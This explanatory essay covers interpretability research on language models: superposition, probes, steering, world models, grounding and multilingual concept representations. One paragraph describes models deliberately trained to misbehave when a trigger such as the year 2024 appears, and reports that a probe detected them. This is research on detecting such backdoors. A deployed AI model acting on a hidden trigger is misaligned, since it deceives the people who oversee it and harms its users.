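# What Language and Neural Representations Encode, and How Far Instructions in Words Can Reach

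## What is inside a language model, and when does it count as encoding something?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to hold conversations and carry out instructions. Users see only the words that go in and come out, but in between the network computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Experiments can partly answer what those vectors represent, whether they resemble language in any useful way, and how far written instructions can shape them. Most of these experiments come from a field called mechanistic interpretability. The field exists because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

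### From a prompt to the next word

A program called the tokenizer splits a prompt such as "Count to five and introspect deeply." into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "five" usually gets its own token, a rarer one such as "introspect" may be split into two, and the full stop is a token too. Each token has an index number, which the model uses to look up a vector, called the token's embedding, in a table. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, the vocabulary holds about 128,000 tokens and each embedding has 4,096 numbers. The model doesn't receive the letters themselves, so if it can spell "five", training must have stored information about the spelling in its weights, the numbers that fill its tables and matrices and stay fixed after training.

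Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector per token position, the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this Llama. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: it computes a query vector at each position and compares it with key vectors from the same position and the earlier ones, and the better the match, the more of that other position's content it adds. The vector at the final full stop can in this way pick up material from "Count" and "five". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position alone. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (for instance ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by another matrix. If h is the residual stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes

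h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

apart from some rescaling. Both steps only add. So the residual stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything that the attention and MLP blocks have written up to there, a sum that Barez and colleagues regard as central to taking these models apart. Researchers use the word activation for the vector at one layer and one position.

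After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 5 for "1", 3 for "One" and 1 for "Sure", the probabilities would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The software samples a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the residual stream starts out, in the first layer, with hardly any information beyond which token is at each position. At the last layer, one matrix multiplication is enough to read off the prediction, but it is much harder to tell what the layers in between write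 into the stream.

### Features and superposition

A neuron is one coordinate inside an MLP. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observe that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Most are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore usually analyse features instead. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and also has a causal bearing on it. They define a concept as any unit of information that recurs across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. This definition of a feature is workable, though Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that there is still no satisfying formal one.

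According to the linear representation hypothesis, this structure is a direction. An activation is roughly a weighted sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is the direction of one feature and each α measures how strongly that feature is present. Adding directions combines concepts, and lengthening a direction intensifies its concept. Much of the idea's appeal comes from older word embeddings, in which adding a fixed step from male to female to the vector for "king" gives a vector near the one for "queen". The pattern was inconsistent even in those embeddings. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that GloVe, a well-known set, solved 75% of the analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

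The hypothesis comes in a strong form (all features are directions) and a weak form (some are). The strong form has clear counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for transformers. The weak form has a lot of support, but Lee and colleagues complain that it is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. They want every such claim to name the model, the layer, the dataset and the exact definition of the feature. They show why the definition matters with the example of a small transformer trained on move records of the board game Othello. Researchers got only 62 to 75% accuracy when they looked for a direction separating black discs from white ones, but 99% when they looked for one separating "my disc" from "your disc". The two descriptions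 carry the same information once one knows whose turn it is, but only the second matches how the network represents the board.

If features are directions, a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 of them at right angles to each other, and a model presumably needs many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis says that models pack in extra features by letting the directions overlap a little. Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this can work. Place their directions 120 degrees apart:

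a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87).

We read a feature by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with zero. If only feature a is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). The three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0 and match the features' true strengths. If a and b are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identify the right features but at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel to (0, 0) and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore works well only when features are rare. If each is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are present together on about 0.7% of inputs, compared with half of all inputs if each is present half the time.

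Elhage and colleagues trained small networks of this form, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x lists the features, the columns of W are their directions and b is an adjustable offset. Given five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when all were common, and stored more when they were rare. Without the ReLU, it never stored more features than it had dimensions. Five evenly spaced directions in a plane are only 72 degrees apart, so each feature produces a false reading of 0.31 in its neighbours, which a negative offset can cancel. In thousands of dimensions the overlaps can be far smaller, because a great many directions can be almost at right angles to each other.

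This demonstrates superposition in toy networks. Superposition plausibly occurs in large models too, but Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has as many neurons as features.

### Methods for looking inside

The oldest tool in regular use is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from activations. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on 25 models to recover a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection (past tense). Simple linear probes identified the inflection with accuracy of roughly 0.9 or better at every layer in most of the languages tested. The dictionary form was easy to recover in early layers but harder in later ones, with accuracy in one model falling from 0.9 to 0.3. The main problem with probes is that they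 find correlations. For example, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that a probe for grammatical category may really be recognising individual words, from which the category follows. Researchers can partly address this with a control task, in which they give each word a random label and train the same probe on those labels. If the probe predicts the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, its original result is suspect.

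Probes find only the features researchers choose to look for, so researchers also use sparse autoencoders to try to find features without naming them first. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation h, turns it into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds h as ĥ from a dictionary of directions, one per entry. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of z. Researchers then inspect the texts on which each entry is active and label it. The best-known result is an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet; increasing its value made the model write about the bridge. But Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, which makes it hard to regard them as the model's own units. The rebuilt activations also lose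 a good deal of information. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with ones rebuilt from a 16-million-entry dictionary, its predictions fell to the level of a model with a tenth of the training compute.

The logit lens is a simpler method that applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation, as if that layer were the last, and returns a ranked list of tokens. Comparing these lists across layers shows how a prediction develops. Because the method wrongly assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, the list is often gibberish in early layers. Later variants correct for this mismatch. One of them, the Jacobian lens, ranks tokens by an activation's average effect on what the model may output now or later.

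Unlike these methods, activation patching changes the model's activations. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, say "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", copies an activation from the second run into the first, and measures how far the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". A large shift shows that the activation matters to the answer. No shift is weaker evidence that it doesn't matter, because a model may carry the same information along several routes at once. Patching also doesn't identify what the activation holds, which might be the country, the capital, or an intermediate signal that a later layer needs.

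Steering adds a chosen vector v to an activation h while the model is running, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. v is often the average activation on texts that show some behaviour minus the average on texts that do not. Vectors made this way can strongly raise or lower a model's tendency to refuse requests. However, a vector that works on some prompts may fail on others, and even when it works, it may change the behaviour indirectly.

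A probe's direction can be a poor choice for v. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction along which a model writes a feature can be almost at right angles to the direction that best reads it. Suppose the model writes feature A along (1, 0.1) and feature B along (1, 0). A probe that reads A without picking up B has to point along (0, 1). Adding (0, 0.1) to an activation is the same as adding A and subtracting B, so steering with the probe's direction turns A up and B down.

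### Information present and information used

In one sense, the activations contain every fact that anyone could work out from a prompt's text, because the embeddings determine the tokens. A decoder of unlimited power could recover all these facts from the first layer. Saying that a model encodes a fact is therefore informative only if the decoder has to be simple, so that the model rather than the decoder has computed the fact. This is why researchers prefer linear probes and check them against control tasks.

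Even a simple, sound probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and all later computation depends only on the first. A probe could predict some property perfectly from the second coordinate, even though setting that coordinate to zero would change no output. The same may be true of some information in real models. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists information that probes have recovered from the residual stream beyond the next-token prediction, including the correct answer in cases where the model stated a false one.

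The natural way to test whether a model uses information is to delete it. Amnesic probing removes the component of h along the probe's direction w, which gives h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. If the model then does worse at its task, it was relying on something in that direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarizes the original finding that a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that patching in the middle layers changed the answer although probes recovered little about the count there. A probe could read the count from final-layer tokens, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

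Whether it is enough to show that information is present in a model depends on the purpose. For a warning system, it may be. Barez and colleagues describe models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger, such as the year 2024, appeared in the prompt. A linear probe built only from yes-or-no answers to questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?" separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones, scoring over 99% on a standard measure. The probe did not explain the misbehaviour, but a detector does not need to. A claim about how a model reasons, or why it followed an instruction, is a claim about what information the model uses, so it needs evidence from an intervention such as patching, deletion or steering.

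### Three senses of "linguistic"

People who ask whether a model's inner states are linguistic can mean different things. They may be asking whether a state carries information about language, such as the past-tense information that Li and Subramani recovered, or information about spelling, rhyme or parts of speech. Language models almost certainly have some information of this kind.

They may instead mean that a state is nameable: it corresponds to something one could put into words. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is nameable, though it is not about language. Researchers use the stricter term "verbalizable" for a state that the model itself could report if asked. A state can be nameable without being verbalizable. For example, researchers can describe a state of the Othello network as "my disc", but the network cannot report it because it outputs only moves.

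Finally, they may mean that a state is like a sentence, in that it has parts and its meaning depends on which part fills which role. This idea comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that thinking takes place in an inner system of symbols that has its own grammar and need not be English or any other spoken language. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn later defended the idea by arguing that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, as one would expect if both thoughts use the same parts in a different arrangement.

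A plain sum of features lacks the structure of a sentence. If "dog" is (1, 0) and "man" is (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1), whoever bit whom. Similarly, Sharkey and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders treat an activation as a "bag of features" with no internal structure. But vectors with enough dimensions can also represent roles. If the first two coordinates stand for the biter and the last two for the bitten, "dog bites man" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "man bites dog" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). A transformer can also represent the dog and the man at different token positions. So knowing that models compute with vectors isn't enough to tell whether Fodor's picture fits them. We also need to know whether they bind parts to roles, and whether they do it in the same way from one sentence to the next.

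We can infer little about the other senses from a positive answer in one. For example, a direction for plural nouns is about language but isn't sentence-like. A structure that binds agents to actions could be thoroughly sentence-like even if the model can't report it.

### What an instruction is to a model

A transformer receives instructions and all other text in a single sequence of tokens. The software that runs an assistant puts the company's standing instructions and the user's requests into this sequence, with special tokens to mark who is speaking. The model turns the tokens into embeddings, and at each layer attention can carry information from the instruction's positions to later ones, including those where the model generates the reply. The weights do not change, so an instruction, however clear, can affect the reply only by changing activations at these later positions.

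The second half of the counting prompt had such an effect, changing Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations without visibly changing its text. The model counted to five and wrote nothing about introspection. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that during the counting, the Jacobian lens still ranked words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" near the top, along with "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the reply.

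Instructing and steering both change a model's activations. Steering can add any vector at any layer, while an instruction can bring about only the activations that some sequence of tokens produces. When a person tells a model to be "fair", for example, the weights learned in training determine which activations follow from that token.

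## What does text tell a model about the world, and what does it leave out?

The weights that determine how a model responds to an instruction, including a word like "fair", come mostly from training the model to predict text that people wrote, though developers now also train it on images and on people's ratings of its replies. Linguists and philosophers were arguing about how much anyone could learn from predicting text long before the current models existed.

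### Learning from context

In 1957 the British linguist J. R. Firth wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". His remark reflects what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, so we can learn something about a word's meaning by recording its contexts. Suppose that in a collection of texts "tea" appears 8 times near "drink", 6 times near "cup" and never near "knot". The counts for "coffee" are 9, 5 and 0, and those for "rope" are 0, 0 and 7. If we treat each word's counts as a vector, "tea" and "coffee" point in nearly the same direction (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.99), while "rope" is at right angles to both.

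A learner could know that tea resembles coffee and still know very little about tea. Predicting the next word can require more than knowing which words are similar. One example is the passage "Ana left her phone in the drawer and her keys in the bag. Ben swapped them. Ana's phone is now in the". The right continuation is "bag", even though the text puts "phone" near "drawer". Training penalises a model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next word, so the penalty is 0.69 if the model gives "bag" a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 if it gives 0.99. Over millions of different passages like this one, a model can keep the penalty low by tracking where things are, but not by memorising word pairs.

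*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls the result an implicit world model, because nobody programs the knowledge in. "World model" has several uses. In interpretability, according to *MetaOthello* (2026), it now means an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. In Ana's case, that state is the location of the phone and the keys.

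Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, consider worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. They prove that if a model allows exactly the legal next tokens after every possible sequence, it can generate exactly the sequences that the world permits. Getting almost every prediction right does not guarantee a similar result. In their example, a version of Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and 1,000 rows high until it is full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random proposes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

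### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning at all. They define meaning as the relation between linguistic forms (sounds, marks or bytes) and the communicative intents that people use those forms to evoke. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. Text contains only the forms, so they conclude that no amount of it is enough to learn the relation.

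"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates the limits of learning from text alone with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and write to each other through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen any of the things they write about, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, since such messages mainly need to be friendly and coherent. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only reply with stock praise, which A accepts because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

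Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants give sensible advice about bears, so the story no longer predicts how language models behave. But the argument was about systems that learn from form alone, and few current models do. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from records of which utterances succeeded. They also accept that it could learn some from the unit tests in published code, which specify what a program should return for a given input, if it can interpret them. The web is full of similar material, such as repair guides where readers report what happened when they tried the fix. If all of this counts, it is hard to find a large body of text that is pure form.

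Other critics reject the definition of meaning. On a conceptual-role view, a word's meaning lies largely in its connections to other concepts and the inferences it supports. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended this view for language models in 2022, pointing out that people understand many words that have no object to point at. The standing objection, which Bender and Koller take from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, is that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. I think this objection is weaker for a very large web of relations than for a dictionary.

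Even without city names, a table with enough distances between cities would fit the globe in only one way. Harnad's point still holds in part, because someone needs a globe to fit the table to.

A further reply is that words can refer through their history. In the 1970s Hilary Putnam, who could not tell an elm from a beech, argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because others in his community could tell the difference. Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names, which pass from speaker to speaker. In 2023 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extended this argument to language models, whose words may refer because models get them from people whose words already do. Whether they do depends partly on whether a speaker must intend to use a word as others do, and whether a model has that intention. Even if the octopus's "coconut" refers to coconuts, the octopus couldn't recognise one,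 so this kind of reference is little help to A. For people who write instructions, reference matters less than how closely the relations inside a model match those in the world, which experimenters can measure.

### A board and a map

The best-known measurement used the Othello network with the "my disc" directions. In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, so the legal moves depend on the whole board, which a list of past moves doesn't show. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one per playable square, and it received no information about the rules or the existence of a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before.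 Memorising games can't explain this. When the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible openings, about a quarter of all games, the error rate on the full set of openings was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. A small nonlinear probe was wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe read a different disc on one square, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. This is strong evidence that the network computes the state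 of the board and uses it to choose moves.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got similar control over the network just by adding vectors to its activations. The network can also predict legal moves without relying on its representation of the board. They found that from about the middle of a game, it sometimes computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this happened more often as the game went on. Simpler rules may be enough when few empty squares are left. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including Mistral and Llama 2, and concluded that all of them learn the board's layout.

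Ordinary writing, unlike an Othello record, is incomplete and contains mistakes. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of almost 40,000 places through Llama 2 models, which were trained on ordinary text, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest model, the probes explained 91% of the variation in location for places around the world, 86% for those in the United States and 36% for those in New York City, many of which are obscure. Similar probes explained 84% of the variation in when historical figures died and 89% in when songs, films and books came out.

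A probe might do well here even if the model represented only which country a place is in, because the probe could learn where each country lies. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time when training the probe. For the countries left out, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where chance is 0.5. The probes tended to put those places in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong coordinates. We would expect this if the model had learned relative positions from text and the probe converted them to latitude and longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark call the evidence weak, since features for overlapping regions could produce a similar pattern. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) has since recovered dates and US locations from a smaller Llama 2 as curved shapes.

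### Coherent or patchy?

A probe can find a location for every place name even if the model's knowledge of how places connect is incoherent. Vafa and colleagues showed this with transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between Manhattan intersections. Some learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and some from random walks. They tested whether a model "compresses" correctly, meaning that it allows the same continuations after any two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. They also replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones, like the detours a road closure might force.

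| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection read by probe | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, half of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 99% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 96% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 97% |

Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-route model's valid routes from 99% to 69%. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and nonexistent flyovers. A true map with random mistakes added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan, so random mistakes alone do not explain the model's errors. Still, the random-walk model handled detours well. It was trained on far more routes, and far more varied ones, than the shortest-route model, which suggests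 that coherence depends heavily on the training data.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model can apply what it has learned to a new task. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until its predictions were almost perfect, then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For each of five samples of solar systems, they searched for the formula that best fitted the model's force predictions. They got five different formulas, none of which was Newton's and some of which did not include distance.

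In the same study, the researchers further trained Othello models to draw the board. The models often got it wrong, but in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. They had recovered as much of the board as they needed to predict moves. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' findings, because a network can use a board representation for the task it was trained on even if that representation is incomplete or hard to reuse.

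*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) shows that the orbit result depended on the model's design. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and at the start of training the embeddings of neighbouring positions were no more similar than those of distant ones. When Liu and colleagues supplied plain numbers instead and added noise to the training examples, a transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited attention to the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces. Both versions can predict orbits, so the record of past positions alone didn't determine which explanation the model would learn.

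Language models trained on ordinary text also have uneven world models. *From Word to World* (2025) used a fine-tuned model to simulate text-based environments and checked whether sequences of actions that worked in the simulation also worked in the real environment. They did so 91 to 96% of the time in three highly structured environments, but typically less than 80% of the time in an online shop, where search results vary widely. *World Agent* (2026) tested eight models on keeping a simulated world running. Their scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure, and every model was weakest at checking causal relations.

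### Touch, taste and movement

Text may also be a poor source for some kinds of knowledge. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Some ratings covered general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others covered how much people experience what the word refers to through each of six senses, or through actions with each of five parts of the body.

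The researchers tested whether a model agreed with a person less than two people agreed with each other. They found no sign of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons for general qualities, 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of the sensory and movement comparisons that showed no sign of lower agreement involved GPT-4. People may write less about how movements feel, or learning how they feel may require a body.

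GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were not. The models trained on images agreed better with people mainly on dimensions that people associate with sight, including touch and how easy something is to picture. The strength of a dimension's association with sight explained 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM 2 to Gemini. This fits the idea that images supply some of what text leaves out, but the newer models probably differed from the older ones in other ways too.

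Newer models still differ from people. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on abstract words such as "justice". Asked to list whatever came to mind, models gave more word associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states. The best model's pattern of answers correlated with people's at 0.37, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. But when the researchers asked for ratings of how strongly words relate to emotion, touch and so on, the best correlation was 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models did better at the ratings but not at the lists. Models therefore have much of this knowledge and can use it when asked directly, but they don't draw on it unprompted the way people do.

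### What goes without saying

Writers also leave out things they could easily say, because readers already know them. The phrase "four-legged dog" is rare, for example, although nearly all dogs have four legs. Researchers call this mismatch reporting bias. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme, who described it in 2013, found that "murdered" appeared more often than "breathed" in a large collection of text.

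A model can often fill such gaps by inference. Writers mention it when a dog has three legs, which implies that most dogs don't. But the inference isn't reliable. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) reports that language models may judge "a person breathing" plausible and "a dentist breathing" implausible. Explicitly telling a model which categories belong to which did not remove the inconsistency. A likely cause is that few sentences mention dentists breathing, though the example doesn't prove it.

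The Othello results suggest another reason why omissions matter. Those models tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. If this carries over to language, training does little to make a model distinguish between situations that people would describe in the same words, even when the difference would matter to someone acting in them.

An instruction is a short text that leaves out most of what its writer takes for granted. Bender and Koller stress how much work listeners do to recover what a speaker intends. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the person has to work out that this means posing with a hand inside the coat. Similarly, someone who tells an assistant to delete the duplicate photos in a folder probably also wants it to keep the sharpest copy of each and leave the backup drive alone. A model may well fill in these conditions correctly,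 because people have written plenty of advice about duplicate files, but it can't learn from its training text that two nearly identical portraits in this folder show twins.

The owner could add a sentence about the twins, but only after realising that the model might not know. Longer instructions also rely on background knowledge, such as what counts as "nearly identical". For facts about a particular situation, letting the model look or ask may help more. *From Word to World* found that supplying real observations substantially reduced the errors in the online shop simulations that had drifted.

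## Do models think in English, or in no language at all?

An instruction has to be written in some language, and models are trained on far more text in one language than in any other. English made up about 90% of the training text of Llama 2, a family of models Meta released in 2023, while German made up 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%. Llama 2 can still answer in German and Chinese. A common guess was that such models translate their input into English, work out the answer in English, and translate the answer at the end.

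### English words in the middle layers

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested this guess with prompts that have one obvious next word. In the translation task, a prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" (flower) and a gap for the Chinese word, "花". In the fill-in task, the model had to supply the missing word in a Chinese sentence, such as the translation of "A '___' is used to play sports like soccer and basketball". The researchers picked 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so that they could use the logit lens to read the probability of both versions at every layer.

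In the first 40 of the largest Llama 2's 80 layers, neither the English nor the Chinese word appeared, and the lens spread its probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. The English word ranked first from about layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The smaller models went through the same stages. The translation prompt contained no English, so "flower" must have come from the model.

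But the model may not have translated anything into English. The logit lens can only return tokens, so it returns the nearest ones, whatever the activation represents. Suppose an activation has three coordinates: how strongly it represents a flower, how strongly it represents Chinese, and everything else the model represents. Let the output vector for "flower" be (0.9, −0.4, 0) and the one for "花" be (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the English token is closer to the flower direction. The activation (4, 0, 9) represents a flower and no language. It gives "flower" a score of 3.6 and "花" a score of 2.4, so if these were the only two tokens, the lens would give the English one a probability of 77%. If later layers change the activation to (4, 3, 0), the scores become 2.4 and 4.8, and the Chinese token gets 92%. The lens shows English and then Chinese, although the earlier activation contained nothing specifically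 English.

Wendler and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. They measured how much an activation overlaps with the output vectors of the vocabulary, on a scale where a typical token's own vector scores 100%. The score stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to about 30%. The lens therefore misses most of what the middle layers hold, like the 9 in the example. They conclude that these layers work with concepts, and that the concepts lie nearer to English words because the model was trained on so much English. The experiment suggests that the middle states are nameable and that their nearest names are English, but not that the states are made of English words.

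### Swapping the concept and keeping the language

If a model represents concepts and languages separately, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this with activation patching on the smallest Llama 2 model. They used one prompt to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and another to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. Patching before layer 12 left the output as "lemon" in Chinese. Patching between layers 12 and 16 changed it to "limone", Italian for lemon, and patching later layers changed it to "libro", Italian for book. So at this position, the model determined the output language several layers before the concept.

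The researchers then copied activations from a different place, the last token of the German word for "book", into the position of the French word for "lemon". The model now wrote "book" in Chinese. This still leaves open whether it had received a general concept of a book or a specifically German one, which it then translated from German into Chinese. To find out, they averaged the activations for "book" over five prompts with different input languages: German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each activation is a shared concept plus a language part, averaging keeps the concept and blurs the language:

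average = concept + (language₁ + … + language₅) / 5.

The averaged activation made the correct Chinese word more likely than an activation from one language did. If the concept and the language were fused, averaging should have garbled the concept. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages gave no such improvement, so the gain didn't come just from smoothing out noise. The result held for several other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Models could also define the averaged concept about as well as they could when given the word itself.

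This is good evidence that the models don't keep a separate concept of a book for each language. It is weaker evidence that the shared concept isn't English, because if a model turned each of the five words into something like the English "book", their average would translate just as well. The test words were also simple, and Dumas and colleagues point out that they didn't study concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

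In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a more complicated computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They built a copy of the model in which 30 million features that people can inspect replace the MLP neurons, and traced which features influenced the answer. They then tested their findings by changing those features in the original model.

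| Part of the computation | What the researchers put in its place | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|
| The operation ("opposite of") | "Synonym" features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| The word ("small") | "Hot" features from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| The language | Features that detect a different language | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

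The swaps worked in French and Chinese even though the new "synonym" and "hot" features came from English prompts. Of the 27 features that the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten were among the most influential features every time. The operation swap started to work only when the "synonym" features were at about four times their normal strength, and the researchers used six times. They say their tracing method gives them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

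Of the results on language and concepts, these swaps come closest to showing something sentence-like. The computation has parts with different jobs, and a replacement part does the same job as the old one. But the three parts are an operation, an adjective and a language, which are easy to tell apart because they are different kinds of thing. A sentence-like system must also track which of two similar things fills which role, such as who bites whom in "dog bites man", and the antonym prompts don't test that.

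### How strong is the pull towards English?

Lindsey and colleagues also found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features that promote "large" in any language had stronger direct connections to the English word than to its equivalents in other languages. Answers in French or Chinese relied more on extra features for that language. They describe this as a multilingual representation in which English is the default output.

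Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that models make their key decisions in a space centred on English. They had four models generate sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the layers before the model produced the word. In Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma 2, which was trained mainly on English, and 41% in Aya 23, which was designed for 23 languages. Mixtral (69%) and Llama 3.1 (55%) were in between. Nouns and verbs appeared in English first far more often than small grammatical words did. When Llama 3.1 wrote in French about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers, but no English equivalent of "du" or "le" did.

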